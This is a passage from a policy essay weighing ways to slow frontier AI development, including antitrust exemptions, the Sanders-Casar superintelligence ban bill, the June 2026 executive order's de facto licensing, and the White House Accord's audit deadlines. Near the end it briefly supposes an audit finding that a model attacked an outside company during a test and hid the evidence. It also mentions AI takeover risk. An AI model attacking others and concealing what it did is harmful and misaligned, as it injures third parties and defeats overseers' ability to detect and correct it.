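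A better solution may be for Congress to require the slowdown. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required every leading developer to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. This would suit doomers, who don't want a company to be able to quit the slowdown when it gets ahead. It would also suit antitrust critics, since elected officials would set the limits in public and the companies would get no general permission to coordinate. But Felstead considers legislation the least likely option in the near term. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have introduced a narrower bill that would exempt some cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

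A US antitrust waiver also wouldn't bind other countries' competition authorities. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable guidance on standards that competitors agree on is about sustainability.

### What the extra time would be for

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, doubts that a delay would help even if the doomers are right about the technology. He argues that people who want to "buy time" assume society will use it to make wiser decisions, but never explain how. He thinks American institutions are getting less competent, so if a pause delayed superintelligence from 2027 to 2032, a worse government might have to deal with it. Since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or when institutions will improve, a delay could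 do harm as easily as good.

Landau-Taylor also thinks that alarm about AI tends to speed up its development. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by what is now MIRI, and Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired OpenAI's founders. Landau-Taylor expects governments to respond the same way. He predicts that Washington will develop AI for the military, and employ many of the same researchers, if activists convince it that AI will decide the future.

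But most people who want a slowdown want the time for alignment research. Knowledge accumulates even while governments get worse, so researchers would know more in 2032 than in 2027. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models have only recently become worth studying. He compares learning about alignment from the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks one or two extra years now could greatly reduce the risk. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that if AI is dangerous, it will probably do some damage before it can kill everyone, so slower progress gives people longer to learn from each accident.

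These replies answer the claim that delay has no purpose, but solving the problem still depends on institutions. If researchers find a method that makes models safer but 30% more expensive, someone has to make every company use it. Someone also has to act on the warnings. Delay makes a good decision possible, but Landau-Taylor is right that it doesn't guarantee one.

His prediction about the military has some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. This doesn't show that the doomers caused the arrangement, since armies want useful software whether or not anyone warns them about extinction. But a slowdown that covered only private companies might miss this kind of government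 work.

Landau-Taylor would prefer to repair government, universities and companies in general, because competent institutions would help whenever superintelligence arrived and would be worth having even if it never did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fully agree, and a doomer might too. But the doomer would add that rebuilding institutions takes decades and that Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10%.

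### Three policies from 2026

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on September 3. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a superintelligence and pause all advanced development until a new federal regulator had clear rules in place. The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements to prevent a superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

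The ban and the search for a treaty come from the doomers. The language comes from the critics of corporate power, since Sanders's office says the purpose is to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. The sponsors blame the oligarchs and see the machines as the danger, and they find no conflict between the two because blame and danger are separate questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would get the normal legislative process they ask for and very little else. Someone worried about tyranny would want to know whether the term "entity" includes the Pentagon.

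The bill's definitions of superintelligence are a problem for everyone. The first covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that anyone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than what most doomers mean by superintelligence. Reason argued in November that the bill would outlaw existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what doomers fear, but nobody knows how to test for it safely.

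The bill hasn't become law. According to Reason, Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported in December that Sanders had called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Transformer pointed out after the elections that strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

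#### The June order and licensing in practice

In June Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 10, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to go further, with mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous models.

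Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, reports that the department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

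Doomers can find it somewhat reassuring that a government can stop the release of a frontier model within days. But this power, like the one Amodei proposed, covers only release. Critics of corporate power get a state willing to act against a large company, but without the published rules or courts they hoped would guide it. Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and this system seems to offer little protection against either.

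The framework also fares badly by the criteria Kapoor and Narayanan use to identify extraordinary interventions, because it restricts companies before any harm has occurred and bypasses Congress. People who fear a president with too much control over AI should probably be the most alarmed, because if officials can hold back a model without giving a reason, they can also use that power to reward loyalty. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether officials have used it this way.

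#### The White House Accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and the companies signed on September 29. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," so the title doesn't mean that the accord addresses superintelligence in the doomers' sense.

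The Accord includes outside audits, which most camps support, but leaves out legal compulsion, which nearly all of them want. Its commitments with deadlines wouldn't slow anyone's research, so doomers gain only some extra chances to notice trouble. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the Accord is a modest intervention with a useful purpose. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so for at least that month they may have to judge each company by its own rules.

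Critics will ask who pays the auditors, as Karpf did about the evaluators in Amodei's plan. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do to end up applying for such jobs. He thinks the evaluators are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

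The comparison may be too harsh on evaluators who can publish whatever they find, as Anthropic promises. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise once the findings become embarrassing. As of early December neither deadline had passed, so nobody could yet say whether the audits would be any good.

### What almost everyone would support

In a joint text for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial. They also agreed that governments should get much better at tracking what AI companies are doing, and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company automates its own research without telling anyone. The two sides disagree about nearly everything that will happen after 2030, but they can support the same measures because the information is useful to both. If ordinary controls work,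 the reports will show it, and they may also give the first warning that those controls are starting to fail.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) turns this into a general strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently later, if it becomes clear that they must. Doomers will think waiting is the weak point, since they expect the clearest evidence to arrive too late. But they have no reason to oppose building that ability, because inspectors who can understand a training run would be just as necessary under a halt.

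The measures both sides support have to be drafted carefully to be useful. Transparency rules have to cover models that companies use only internally. A law that applies only to products a company sells would not have covered the system most responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and it would also not cover a secret intelligence explosion. Protection for safety research has to include outsiders who test models without permission, because companies can otherwise threaten to sue them or close their accounts. Employees need a safe way to report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, because much of what worries people about AI is legal.

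Amodei lists transparency laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic supported. Yildirim describes two federal proposals from September that differ over who should do the auditing. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs, would make the leading companies admit independent verification organisations. A plan by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors. Critics of the companies should prefer government auditors, while anyone alarmed by the June order may prefer private ones. Congress could use both and require each to publish its findings, which would make it harder for a company or a president to hide unfavourable findings.

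The camps would again want different responses if an audit found a problem. Suppose an auditor reports that a model attacked an outside company during a test and then hid the evidence. A doomer would want training to stop, Stoller would want a prosecutor to read the report, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want every hospital to learn how the attack worked. The same audit could lead to all three responses, provided the report goes to someone other than the company that built the model.
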